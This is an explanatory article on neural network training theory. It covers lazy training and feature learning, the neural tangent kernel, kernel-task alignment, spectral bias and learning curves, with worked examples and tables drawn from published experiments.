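# Falling test loss and feature learning in neural networks: how a network can improve while its features stay fixed

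## Loss, features and the two ways a network can train

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The training loss is the average loss over the training examples, and the test loss is the average over examples not used in training. A low test loss is the usual evidence of generalization, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes as the ability to predict accurately on new data from the same distribution.

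A network's features are the intermediate quantities it computes between input and output. In an image network, for example, one feature may take a high value wherever the picture contains an edge. Much of the interest in deep learning comes from networks' ability to learn such features from data without anyone designing them. A network's loss on new data can keep falling because the network learns new features or because it reweights features it had before training, even randomly generated ones.

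### Training one layer or both

The smallest network that shows the difference has a hidden layer and an output layer:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x)

Here x is the input, a list of numbers, and the sum runs over N hidden units. Unit i takes the dot product of the input with its own hidden weights wᵢ and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ. σ is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The values σ(wᵢ · x) are the network's features in the everyday sense. The output layer multiplies each feature by an output weight aᵢ and adds the results. All the weights start at random values.

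Gradient descent, the standard training method, computes the derivative of the training loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For very small steps this becomes a differential equation, dθ/dt = −η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, L is the training loss and η is the learning rate.

If only the output weights aᵢ change, the hidden units stay the random functions they were at the start, and training is linear regression on N fixed features. With a squared-error loss the problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The test loss can still fall a long way if some weighted sum of the random features comes close to the target.

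If the hidden weights also move, each wᵢ can turn toward the input directions on which the answer depends, and the features change. Training both layers does not always have this effect. In some networks, every weight trains and the training loss falls nearly to zero, yet the hidden units end up almost unchanged. Describing these networks requires a broader notion of a feature.

### The linearized network and the tangent kernel

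The linearized network is the first-order approximation of a network around its starting weights θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The linearized network is linear in the weights, but its output can be as nonlinear in the input x as that of the original network. In kernel theory, its features are the entries of the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀), which take the place of the hidden units above. Each entry is the rate at which the output at x changes with one weight. For the two-layer network, the entry for aᵢ is σ(wᵢ · x)/√N, which is the everyday feature up to a constant. The entries for wᵢ are aᵢ σ′(wᵢ · x) x/√N, where σ′ is the derivative of σ.

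The tangent kernel, or neural tangent kernel (NTK), is the inner product of two such gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

It serves as a measure of similarity between two inputs. For the two-layer network it splits into a part from each layer, as Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, works out:

K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ σ(wᵢ · x) σ(wᵢ · x′) + aᵢ² σ′(wᵢ · x) σ′(wᵢ · x′) (x · x′) ]

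The first term comes from the output weights and the second from the hidden weights. Freezing the hidden layer removes the second term.

The kernel matters because it governs how the output moves. Applying the chain rule to gradient descent, with loss ½(f − y)² averaged over n training examples (xⱼ, yⱼ), gives

df(x)/dt = −(η/n) Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)

The equation means that gradient descent shifts the output at x to correct for the current error on each training example xⱼ, in proportion to the similarity between x and xⱼ. It holds for any network of this kind at any moment in training, whether or not x is a training input. K changes during training in some networks and stays fixed in others.

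When K stays fixed, the network carries out a kernel method. It predicts the answer for a new input from that input's similarity to the training inputs, using a similarity rule that does not depend on the answers. Halverson shows that with the squared loss, given enough time, the network reproduces every training answer and interpolates between them elsewhere. The hidden weights move during training, but so little that the gradients, and therefore the features, stay the same.

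### The lazy regime and the feature-learning regime

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the tangent kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, which studies fully connected networks as the width of the hidden layers goes to infinity. They proved that, in this limit, the kernel at the start of training depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, not on their random draw. They also proved that the kernel then stays constant during training, so an infinitely wide network of this type is exactly a kernel method.

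The reason is the factor 1/√N. In the two-layer network, the derivative of the output with respect to a single weight is of order 1/√N, so gradient descent changes each weight by about that much. The resulting change in the output is the derivative times the weight change, or about 1/N. Since the changes across all N hidden units reduce the error, they add up to a change in the output of order one. Each feature changes by only about 1/√N, which approaches zero as N grows.

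Jacot and colleagues note the same effect in deep networks, where each hidden activation changes less as width grows but the collective change stays significant. They call this learning in the lower layers, while Halverson says that the network learns no features in the same limit. The two descriptions are mathematically compatible because the hidden weights contribute to the fit while the hidden representation stays near its starting point.

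Real networks have finite width, so their kernels may change during training. Jacot and colleagues computed the kernel of a four-layer network before training and after 200 steps, using ten random starts at each of two widths. The kernel visibly grew at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000.

Width turned out to be only one route to this behavior. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave it the name lazy training and defined it by comparing a network with its linearization. The two always follow nearly the same path at the start of training. Training is lazy when they remain close until it stops. This happens when the loss drops by a sizable fraction while the derivative of the network with respect to its weights hardly changes. For the squared loss, a sufficient condition is that

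κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖²

is much smaller than one. The first factor is the distance between the starting outputs and the right answers, Df is the first derivative with respect to the weights, and D²f is the second derivative, or curvature. If the slope is steep compared with the curvature and the distance to cover, the network reaches the answers before the curvature has had time to matter. Multiplying the output by a large constant lowers κ, so even a narrow network can be lazy.

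Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer network to imitate a smaller ReLU network with three hidden units. When the starting weights were small, the larger network's hidden weights turned toward the weight directions of those three units. When the starting weights were large, the hidden weights barely moved and did not reach those directions, although the training loss came close to zero in both runs. With 100-dimensional inputs, the test error rose as the starting weights grew, then levelled off at exactly the error of the linearized network.

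In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, the tangent kernel and the hidden representations change substantially. The two regimes are ends of a continuum. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) presents a solvable model in which a single number, γ, sets how fast the features evolve. The features are static at γ = 0 and evolve faster as γ increases.

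Their model also makes it harder to distinguish changing features from reweighting them. Its features at any later time are linear combinations of the initial ones, so in one sense no new features appear. But unlike adjusting output weights on top of fixed features, forming these combinations changes the kernel, and therefore which patterns gradient descent learns quickly from then on.

### Measures of feature change

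To place a trained network on this continuum, an experimenter computes the kernel for every pair of n chosen inputs, which gives an n × n matrix, written K₀ at the start of training and Kₜ at a later time t. The simplest measure is the relative change of the kernel, ‖Kₜ − K₀‖ / ‖K₀‖, where ‖K‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

This number has a weakness: it also rises when the kernel merely grows. The growth that Jacot and colleagues saw at width 500 is a case in point, since, as they note, multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate. Centered kernel alignment ignores overall size. It is the cosine similarity between two kernel matrices after centering, a step that removes the part of each kernel that is constant across inputs:

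CKA(K₀, Kₜ) = ⟨K̃₀, K̃ₜ⟩ / (‖K̃₀‖ ‖K̃ₜ‖)

The tilde marks a centered matrix, and the angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. A value of 1 means that the centered kernels agree up to scale. Centering can change this value a lot. On 512 images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the strongest component of a wide network's kernel was almost a constant function. Its eigenvalue was 0.0457, and the next largest was 0.00108. Without centering, a component that large would make almost any two such kernels look alike.

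Neither measure involves the right answers. Kernel-task alignment does:

A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²)

where y is the vector of right answers for the n inputs. The numerator is large when pairs with the same answer have high similarity, or, put in terms of eigenvectors, when much of y lies along the directions in which the kernel is strongest and training fastest.

A small example shows how the measures can differ. Suppose a network is trained to tell cats (+1) from dogs (−1) using four photographs, one of each animal indoors and one of each outdoors. At the start, each photograph has similarity 1 with itself and 0 with the others. Training might double every entry in this kernel. It might instead produce a kernel that groups the photographs by animal, with +1 for a matching pair and −1 for a mismatched pair, or by background in the same way.

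| Kernel after training | Relative change | Centered alignment with the start | Kernel-task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Every entry doubled | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Grouped by animal | 1.73 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Grouped by background | 1.73 | 0.58 | 0 |

The last two kernels have moved equally far from the initial kernel by either measure of change, even though one has become ideal for the task and the other useless for it.

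Bordelon and colleagues capture this difference in an appendix with two definitions of feature learning. Under Definition A, a network learns features if it is not in the lazy regime, meaning that its tangent kernel changes noticeably during training. Under Definition B, it learns useful features if its kernel-task alignment rises above its initial value. In the example, the kernel that groups by background meets Definition A but not Definition B. Doubling every entry of the kernel would also meet Definition A, at least on a literal reading, though it only has the effect of a higher learning rate.

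Definition B is stricter, because alignment cannot improve unless the kernel changes. Neither definition sets a threshold, so whether a borderline network qualifies depends on how much change the experimenter counts as noticeable. Bordelon and colleagues observe that, in their linear-network setting, meeting either definition is not enough to make loss fall at a faster power-law rate, because the task must also be hard for the initial kernel. Testing whether feature change lowers test error requires comparing the network with its linearized version or a fixed kernel on the same data.

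### Do practical networks train lazily?

For a time, the lazy regime seemed like a possible explanation for all of deep learning. A series of papers had proved that very wide networks reach zero training loss quickly while their weights barely move, and the theory gave exact formulas for the trained network. If practical networks had behaved this way, a falling test loss would never have been a sign of new features.

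Chizat and colleagues concluded early on that lazy training was unlikely to be behind the successes of neural networks on difficult high-dimensional tasks, because they found that convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, performed worse when pushed into the lazy regime. Infinitely wide networks also don't have to be lazy. Several theorists, including Chizat and Bach, had already shown this for two-layer networks, and later papers extended the result to networks of any depth. If the output is scaled by 1/N instead of 1/√N, where N is the width, the weights have to move further to produce the same change in output, and the features change with them even in the infinite-width limit.

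In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), including Jacot, write that it is "now widely accepted that infinite-width neural networks can learn features". They add that the absence of feature learning in the original kernel limit suggests it is not the right limit to study. Lavie and colleagues report that practical networks often operate far from the kernel limit, and that when a network's initial kernel fits the task badly, adapting the kernel can substantially reduce the data the network needs.

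The lazy regime is still relevant to real networks. Simon and colleagues write that linearized networks reproduce several phenomena of real training, including power-law loss curves, but often overestimate how much data a network needs. They also cite recent evidence that language models train close to the linearized regime during fine-tuning, when a model that has already learned from a large body of text is trained further. Whether a network trains in the lazy regime may therefore depend on the stage of training as well as on the network.

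The word "feature" has no settled definition, and Simon and colleagues list finding a formal one among the field's ten open problems. They find general agreement that feature learning requires, at a minimum, that a network's hidden activations on a given input change from their starting values. They consider the lazy and rich picture more precise than talk of the concepts inside a network, but less meaningful, because a kernel can change a great deal without anyone being able to name a feature that the network has acquired.

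## A fixed-feature model solved by hand: why its test loss falls

When the tangent kernel is fixed, the equation for a network's output is linear and can be solved exactly. The solution shows how far and how fast test loss can fall when no feature changes.

### One exponential per mode

Suppose first that data are unlimited, so training always uses fresh examples from the same distribution as the test examples. The average over training examples in the equation for the output then becomes an average over the whole distribution. With the learning rate set to one, and f* for the target (the function that gives the right answers),

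df(x)/dt = −E_x′[ K(x, x′) (f(x′) − f*(x′)) ]

where E_x′ is the average over inputs x′. The equation ties the error at each input to the errors at all the others. The kernel's eigenfunctions, or modes, untangle it. A mode φₖ is a function of the input that comes back from averaging against the kernel unchanged, apart from a constant factor, its eigenvalue λₖ:

E_x′[ K(x, x′) φₖ(x′) ] = λₖ φₖ(x)

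The modes are orthonormal: the average of φⱼφₖ is one when j = k and zero otherwise. If they also span the target, the error is a weighted sum of modes, f − f* = Σₖ eₖφₖ. Substituting this sum into the training equation gives a separate equation for each mode, deₖ/dt = −λₖeₖ, with the solution

eₖ(t) = eₖ(0) exp(−λₖt)

If the output starts at zero, eₖ(0) is −cₖ, where cₖ is the target's weight on mode k. The cross terms between modes average to zero in the mean squared error, which leaves

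L(t) = Σₖ cₖ² exp(−2λₖt)

Every term with a positive eigenvalue shrinks, so the test loss falls throughout training. The time a mode takes to lose most of its error is proportional to 1/λₖ, so modes with larger eigenvalues are learned faster. Theorists call this spectral bias. For many common kernels, the high-eigenvalue modes vary slowly across the inputs, so training fits broad trends before fine detail.

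For a worked example, let the inputs be angles x on a circle, all equally likely, and let the kernel be

K(x, x′) = 2 cos(x − x′) + 0.2 cos 3(x − x′) + 0.002 cos 10(x − x′)

Its modes include √2 cos x, √2 cos 3x and √2 cos 10x, with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.001. The matching sine waves are also modes, but they play no part if the target contains only cosines. Give the target squared weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the three cosines. The loss is then

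L(t) = 0.6 e^(−2t) + 0.3 e^(−0.2t) + 0.1 e^(−0.002t)

| Time | Error in cos x | Error in cos 3x | Error in cos 10x | Test loss | Test loss if the target weights were 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.246 | 0.100 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.041 | 0.098 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.082 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.08 |

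The test loss falls by almost 99 percent while the model's features stay the same. Training changes only the weights on three cosine waves. The cos 10x wave is a feature from the start, but it is only √0.001, or about 0.03, times as large as the cos x wave. Its weight therefore has to grow to 10, while the weight on cos x has to reach only 0.77. A small feature also produces a small gradient, so the cos 10x weight grows slowly even though it has the furthest to go.

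The slow mode decays along a single exponential from the start, but its early part can look like a plateau. Between t = 20 and t = 100 the loss drops only from 0.10 to 0.08, and an experimenter who stopped at t = 50 might well conclude that the model had learned all it could. The later fall to 0.014 could be mistaken for the model starting to learn something new, especially on a plot with a logarithmic time axis, where the fall looks abrupt.

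The last column of the table keeps the kernel and swaps the target's largest and smallest weights. At t = 100, the loss is six times as high as with the original target. The only difference is kernel-task alignment, since most of the target now lies in the mode this kernel learns most slowly.

### How a correction at one input reaches others

A lookup table of memorized answers would also reduce the training loss without changing any features. It would not reduce the test loss, because storing the answer for one input doesn't change the output for any other input. Its kernel K(x, x′) is one when the two inputs are identical and zero otherwise.

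With the circle kernel, correcting an error at angle zero shifts the output at x in proportion to K(x, 0). The shift at 10 degrees is 97 percent as large as at zero, and at 90 degrees it is almost zero. At 180 degrees it is nearly full size but in the opposite direction, which suits this target because cos x and cos 3x both change sign when x shifts by 180 degrees. Training with a smooth kernel therefore also changes the predictions at inputs outside the training set. This helps when inputs that are similar under the kernel have related answers. If neighboring inputs had unrelated answers, spreading the corrections would do as much harm as good.

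Finite networks follow the exponentials approximately. Jacot and colleagues derived them for infinitely wide networks, then trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000. They chose a target for which the initial error lay entirely along the second-strongest mode of a kernel on handwritten digits. In theory, the network's function then moves to the target in a straight line, with the error shrinking as exp(−λ₂t). The wider networks deviated less from that line. The narrower ones converged faster than predicted, possibly because their kernels grew during training.

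### A finite training set

With a fixed set of P examples, the training loss keeps falling after the test loss has stopped. *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods* (2021) compares kernel training on a finite sample with the same training on unlimited data. In the second of its three stages, the training error on the finite sample decays to zero, while both models' test errors stay close together and roughly constant. In the third, the model with unlimited data starts to improve again, but the finite-sample model's test error stays where it was, even with more training.

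The height of that plateau depends on the kernel, the target and P. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression*, derived a formula for it using methods from statistical physics. It applies to kernel regression, which is where fixed-kernel training ends up, and it averages over random draws of the training set. In terms of the eigenvalues λₖ and target weights cₖ, the expected test error is

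E(P) = [ Σₖ (1 − ℓₖ)² cₖ² + γσ² ] / (1 − γ)

with

ℓₖ = Pλₖ / (Pλₖ + κ) and γ = (1/P) Σₖ ℓₖ²

Here σ² is the variance of any random noise in the training answers. The number κ solves κ = δ + (κ/P) Σₖ ℓₖ, where δ is the ridge, a penalty on large weights. With δ = 0, the model fits every training answer exactly if it can.

On average, the trained model recovers a fraction ℓₖ of the target's weight on mode k. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, call this fraction the mode's learnability and rederive the theory around it. They prove that the learnabilities of all the modes add up to exactly P when there is no ridge, and to less than P when there is one. Each training example therefore adds at most one unit of learnability, which the modes must share, so no kernel can learn every mode well. Raising one mode's eigenvalue can only increase its own learnability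 and decrease that of the others. The rule for the sum is exact, whereas the formula for test error depends on an approximation that treats the kernel's features as random Gaussian variables.

P examples are enough to learn the modes for which Pλₖ is well above κ. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) worked this out for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where the modes are polynomial-like functions sorted by degree. With about d^m examples, a fixed kernel has learned the modes of degree below m, is learning those of degree m, and has made no progress on higher ones. Trained networks behaved the same way. A four-layer network with 500 units in each hidden layer needed more than 200 examples to start learning a degree-two target and did not learn a degree-four target at any sample size tested.

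### When more data or more training raises the test loss

Under the formula, test error can also rise. Suppose a kernel has 10 strong modes with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 weak modes with eigenvalue 0.001, and there is no ridge. A well-aligned target has 90% of its squared weight spread over the strong modes and 10% over the weak ones, and a poorly aligned target has the reverse. In the noisy case, the noise variance σ² is 0.01, which is 1% of the target's variance.

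| Training examples | Well aligned, no noise | Well aligned, noisy answers | Poorly aligned, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 0.073 | 0.078 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.009 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 |

With a well-aligned target and no noise, 100 examples reduce the error to 0.10. Each strong mode then has a learnability of 0.99 and each weak mode only 0.09, so almost all the error left is in the weak modes. Tripling the data removes only about a quarter of the remaining error.

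With a little noise in the answers, the error climbs back to its starting value at 1,000 examples. The kernel has 1,010 modes, barely more than the number of examples, so fitting every noisy answer exactly takes nearly all the model's freedom and puts large, erratic weights on the weak modes. In the formula, γ comes close to one and the denominator close to zero. With 2,000 examples, the model can no longer fit each answer exactly, and the noise averages out. Canatar and colleagues found similar peaks when they added noise to the labels of two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). A ridge flattens the peak. In Canatar and colleagues' simplest model, where all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, the best ridge equals the noise variance for any number of examples.

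Poor alignment increases error even without noise. With 10 examples, the poorly aligned target gives an error of 1.9, nearly twice that of a model that always answers zero. Ten examples are too few for the model to learn the weak modes, which hold most of the target. Their contribution to the training answers therefore looks like noise, and the model fits it with the strong modes. Canatar and colleagues show that target modes with zero eigenvalue, which the kernel cannot express, act as noise in the same way at every sample size.

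Test loss can also start to rise during a single training run, even with fixed features. Jacot and colleagues point out that low-eigenvalue modes are typically noisier. Since training fits these modes last, stopping early can avoid fitting most of the noise. But fitting the noise is not always harmful. Lavie and colleagues describe cases of benign overfitting, in which the model fits the main structure with its strong modes and uses the weak ones sparingly, to fit a small amount of noise.

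### Alignment on real data

Canatar and colleagues compare tasks by plotting C(ρ), the share of the target's squared weight in the ρ strongest modes. If two targets have the same eigenvalues and no noise, the one with the higher C(ρ) at every ρ has a lower test error, relative to its total weight, at every sample size. Their example uses the kernel of a two-layer network on two tasks, telling handwritten zeros from ones and eights from nines. The eigenvalues were very similar in both tasks, but C(ρ) rose faster for zeros and ones, and accuracy also rose faster as the training set grew. The theoretical curves closely matched the measured ones in both tasks. Comparing two kernels on one target is harder because the eigenvalues change along with the alignment.

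Making these predictions required computing the kernel on the whole dataset and finding its modes numerically. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) avoid that step for kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. These include the tangent kernels of infinitely wide fully connected networks. They approximate each mode by a polynomial in the data's principal directions, the directions along which the inputs vary most. The mode's eigenvalue is the product of the variances along the directions involved, times a constant that depends on the polynomial's degree. For example, the product of the first two directions has eigenvalue c₂v₁v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances and c₂ is the constant for degree two.

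They used these eigenvalues and an estimate of the target's weight on each polynomial to predict test error on several image collections, including ImageNet, a large set of photographs. The approximation is exact only in a limiting case with Gaussian data, and it worked less well on simpler datasets such as MNIST, which are further from Gaussian. But it worked on photographs, so a good part of a fixed kernel's learning curve can be predicted from the variances of the pixels and how the labels relate to them, without training a network.

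### The early training of ordinary networks

Ordinary networks can start out in much the same way, even if their features change later. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proved that a simple linear model can mimic the early training of a two-layer network. The model is linear in the input, apart from one feature that depends on the input's length, so it is far simpler than the linearized network. The network's starting kernel is close to the linear model's, so the kernel's strongest modes are nearly linear functions of the input. The network's width has to be only somewhat larger than the number of input dimensions, and the kernel is free to change later. If the data vary enough in every direction, the match lasts until the linear model has nearly converged.

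In one experiment, a network with 256 hidden units was trained on 20,000 synthetic examples with 50-dimensional inputs. For the first 1,000 steps, its training and test losses were indistinguishable from those of the linear model. The linear model then stopped improving, while the network continued to improve.

They found the same pattern in two deeper networks, one of them convolutional, trained to tell cats from horses in shrunken CIFAR-10 photographs. Here they split the test error into the part that a linear function of the pixels could remove and the remainder. For about 1,000 steps, the networks' test losses were almost identical to the linear model's, and the networks began to reduce the remainder only afterwards.

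That later progress need not come from new features. A fixed kernel also has nonlinear modes, with smaller eigenvalues, and learns them after the linear ones. Both accounts therefore predict that simple functions are learned before complex ones. Karkada and colleagues confirmed this order in three-layer networks that they had verified to be in the feature-learning regime. They trained each network on a single polynomial of Gaussian data or of CIFAR images, and the networks learned the polynomials in the order of the fixed kernel's eigenvalues.

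In the networks whose features changed, the training time needed to bring the error down to 0.1 grew as 1/√λ, whereas the exponential solution for a fixed kernel gives 1/λ. A mode with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller would take 100 times as long to learn with fixed features, but only about 10 times as long in those networks.

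## One network at several output scales: why features stay fixed while the loss falls

Whether a network trains like the fixed-feature model or changes its features can depend on a single number, the output scale α. It multiplies the network's output, so that training fits αf(x; θ) to the answers instead of f(x; θ). Changing α changes how far the weights must move to fit the answers, without adding weights or data. If the output layer is linear, it also doesn't change which functions the network can represent, since making the output weights larger or smaller could have the same effect.

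### The fall in loss against the change in slope

Chizat and colleagues derive their criterion for lazy training from a single step of gradient descent. A small step of size η lowers the loss L by about η‖∇L‖², so the relative fall in loss is

ΔL / L ≈ η‖∇L‖² / L

The same step moves the weights a distance η‖∇L‖. The second derivative D²f limits how much the slope Df can change over that distance:

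‖ΔDf‖ / ‖Df‖ ≤ η‖∇L‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖

Training is lazy when the relative fall in loss is much larger than the relative change in slope. The step size and one factor of ‖∇L‖ cancel, leaving ‖∇L‖/L ≫ ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖. With the squared loss, L is ½‖f − y‖² and ‖∇L‖ is about ‖Df‖ · ‖f − y‖. Substituting both gives the condition κ ≪ 1 from the first section, up to a factor of two.

Multiplying f by α multiplies both of its derivatives by α. The curvature appears once in the numerator of κ and the slope appears squared in the denominator, so

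κ(α) = (1/α) · ‖αf(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖²

This shrinks as 1/α as long as the distance between the initial output and the targets, ‖αf(θ₀) − y‖, stays bounded. A large α would normally increase the initial output too, so experimenters make that output zero. They either subtract f(x; θ₀) from the network's output or initialize the hidden units in pairs with the same incoming weights and opposite output weights.

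The equations of motion lead to the same result. Experimenters usually divide the loss by α² to keep training speeds comparable. The weights then move according to

dθ/dt = −(1/α) Df(θ)ᵀ (αf(θ) − y)

and the output according to

d(αf)/dt = −K (αf − y)

where K = Df Dfᵀ is the tangent kernel of the unscaled network. The scale α slows the weights but cancels out of the output's equation, because each small movement of a weight has α times the effect. The loss therefore falls at about the same speed at any large α, while the weights cover a distance proportional to 1/α. Chizat and colleagues prove that, over a fixed training time and from a starting output of zero, the scaled network's output differs from that of its linearization by an amount of order 1/α. Under mild conditions this also holds at inputs outside the training set, so the test loss approaches that of the linearized network as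 well.

### Examples with one weight and two

The smallest example has one weight w and no input. Its output is α(w² − 1), where α is the output scale, and the target is 1. The weight starts at 1, so the output starts at zero. The model's only feature is the derivative of the output with respect to w, which is 2αw. Training ends when w reaches √(1 + 1/α).

| Output scale α | κ at the start | Final weight | Growth of the slope | Growth of the tangent kernel | Time to halve the error |
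|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 3.32 | 232% | 1,000% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 41% | 100% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 4.9% | 10% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.005 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.17 |

All four runs reach zero loss. At α = 100, the starting slope is 200, so changing the weight by half a percent is enough to get there. The linearized model would stop at w = 1 + 1/(2α). For α = 100, this agrees with the true final weight to four decimal places, but for α = 1 it gives 1.5 instead of 1.41. The last column assumes that the loss is divided by α². With this scaling, the error halves sooner at small α because the weight grows more, which steepens the slope.

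A model without inputs has no test loss. Adding a second weight and two inputs shows how the output scale can affect predictions on new data. Let the output be

α(w₁² − 1)x₁ + α(w₂² − 1)x₂

with both weights starting at 1, and train on a single example, x = (2, 1), with the answer 2. Many pairs of coefficients fit this example exactly, and α determines which pair gradient descent finds. The table gives the mean squared error on new inputs whose two coordinates are independent with mean zero and variance one, for two possible targets. Both targets agree with the training example.

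| Output scale α | Learned coefficients of x₁ and x₂ | Test error if the target is x₁ | Test error if the target is 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.96, 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.82, 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.000 |

At α = 100, the features stay almost fixed, and the coefficients grow in proportion to the inputs, in a ratio of 2 to 1. At α = 0.01, w₁ grows faster because its input is larger. That growth steepens its slope, which makes it grow faster still. By the end of training, the first feature is almost ten times its starting size and the second is about three times its starting size.

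The test error falls with fixed features for both targets. Letting the features change lowers it twenty times further when the target depends only on x₁, but makes it worse when the target is the one that the fixed features happen to suit. The training loss is zero in every case, so it doesn't show whether changing the features helped or hurt.

### Starting weights and width

Ordinary design choices, such as the size of the starting weights, can have the same effect as multiplying a network's output by 100. In a ReLU network with q layers and no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the output by λ^q. Scaling up the starting weights by λ therefore acts like an output scale of λ^q, provided the starting output stays small. In a two-layer network, starting weights ten times as large correspond to α = 100. This is why Chizat and colleagues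 could make the student network from the first section lazy by changing only its starting weights.

Width works through the factor in front of the sum over hidden units. For a two-layer network of width N with a factor s in front, Chizat and colleagues show that the average κ at the start is at most of order

1/√N + 1/(Ns)

With s = 1/√N, both terms shrink as the network widens and training becomes lazy, whereas with s = 1/N, the second term stays at one at any width, so the features can keep changing. The two choices differ only by a factor of √N, so a network of width 10,000 with s = 1/√N is the same as one with s = 1/N and an output scale of 100.

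Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to bending a material. A small force deforms the material in proportion to the force and leaves its atomic structure unchanged, while a larger force rearranges that structure. They also repeated the experiment with a three-unit teacher, changing only the output scale α. A student with 200 hidden units and the factor 1/N was lazy at α = 30 but not at α = 0.1.

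### Image networks at large output scales

In 2019, Chizat and colleagues published further experiments on how lazy training affects test error. With 100-dimensional inputs and the three-unit teacher, they found that as the student grew wider, its test error became high under the 1/√N scaling but stayed close to zero under 1/N. They also trained a student of 50 units on a continuous supply of fresh examples, which rules out overfitting as an explanation. With large starting weights, the student still settled at a higher loss than with small ones, because its fixed features could not express the teacher.

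For a more realistic test, they trained VGG-11, a then widely used convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They raised the output scale α from 1 to 10⁷ in factors of ten and trained for 70 passes through the data. Test accuracy dropped substantially as α grew and then levelled off, as expected once the network matches its linearization.

They then widened two convolutional networks, VGG-11 eightfold and ResNet-18 sevenfold, to see whether extra width would improve the linearized versions' performance. At α = 10⁷, every ReLU unit responded to the same test images before and after training, a sign that the networks were lazy.

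| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, standard training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, standard training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet-18, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Linear method on random features | not given | 84.2% |
| Linear method on hand-designed features | not given | 82.3% |

The gap of 28 percentage points for VGG-11 reflects a failure to fit the training set as well as the benefit of feature learning. The linearized networks had far more weights than training examples and should have been able to fit the training set, but they classified only 55 to 61 percent of it correctly. In the original VGG-11 runs, the training loss was also still far from zero at every α of 10 or more.

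Chizat and colleagues traced this to the tangent kernel's eigenvalues. The largest 0.2 percent were about ten times as large as the rest, which decreased slowly. Most modes, like the cos 10x wave in the circle example, needed much more training than they received. Images made of random pixels gave a similar pattern, which suggests that the problem came from the linearized network and not the photographs.

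The low accuracy therefore reflects unfinished training as well as fixed features. The methods in the last two rows of the table also use fixed features, and their accuracy is much closer to that of standard training. Chizat and colleagues mention another linearized convolutional network that reached 77.4 percent with an architecture that avoids the eigenvalue problem. Their experiments show that lazy training made the networks they tested worse, but not that fixed features in general can't exceed 62 percent.

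### Fully connected networks that did better with fixed features

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, avoided the problem of unfinished training by stopping a run only when the network had classified every training image correctly by a set margin. Their main experiments trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers on 10,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale pictures of clothes. They merged its ten classes into two. They subtracted the network's starting output, varied α over 11 orders of magnitude, and repeated each run with 10 to 20 random starts at several widths.

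The networks had the usual factor 1/√N built in, so the previous argument suggests that laziness should depend on α√N. Geiger and colleagues found this in deep networks too. When they rescaled test error and plotted it against α√N, the curves for different widths coincided. The boundary between the regimes lay at α of order 1/√N. For α far above that boundary, test error matched that of a network whose kernel they had frozen at the start.

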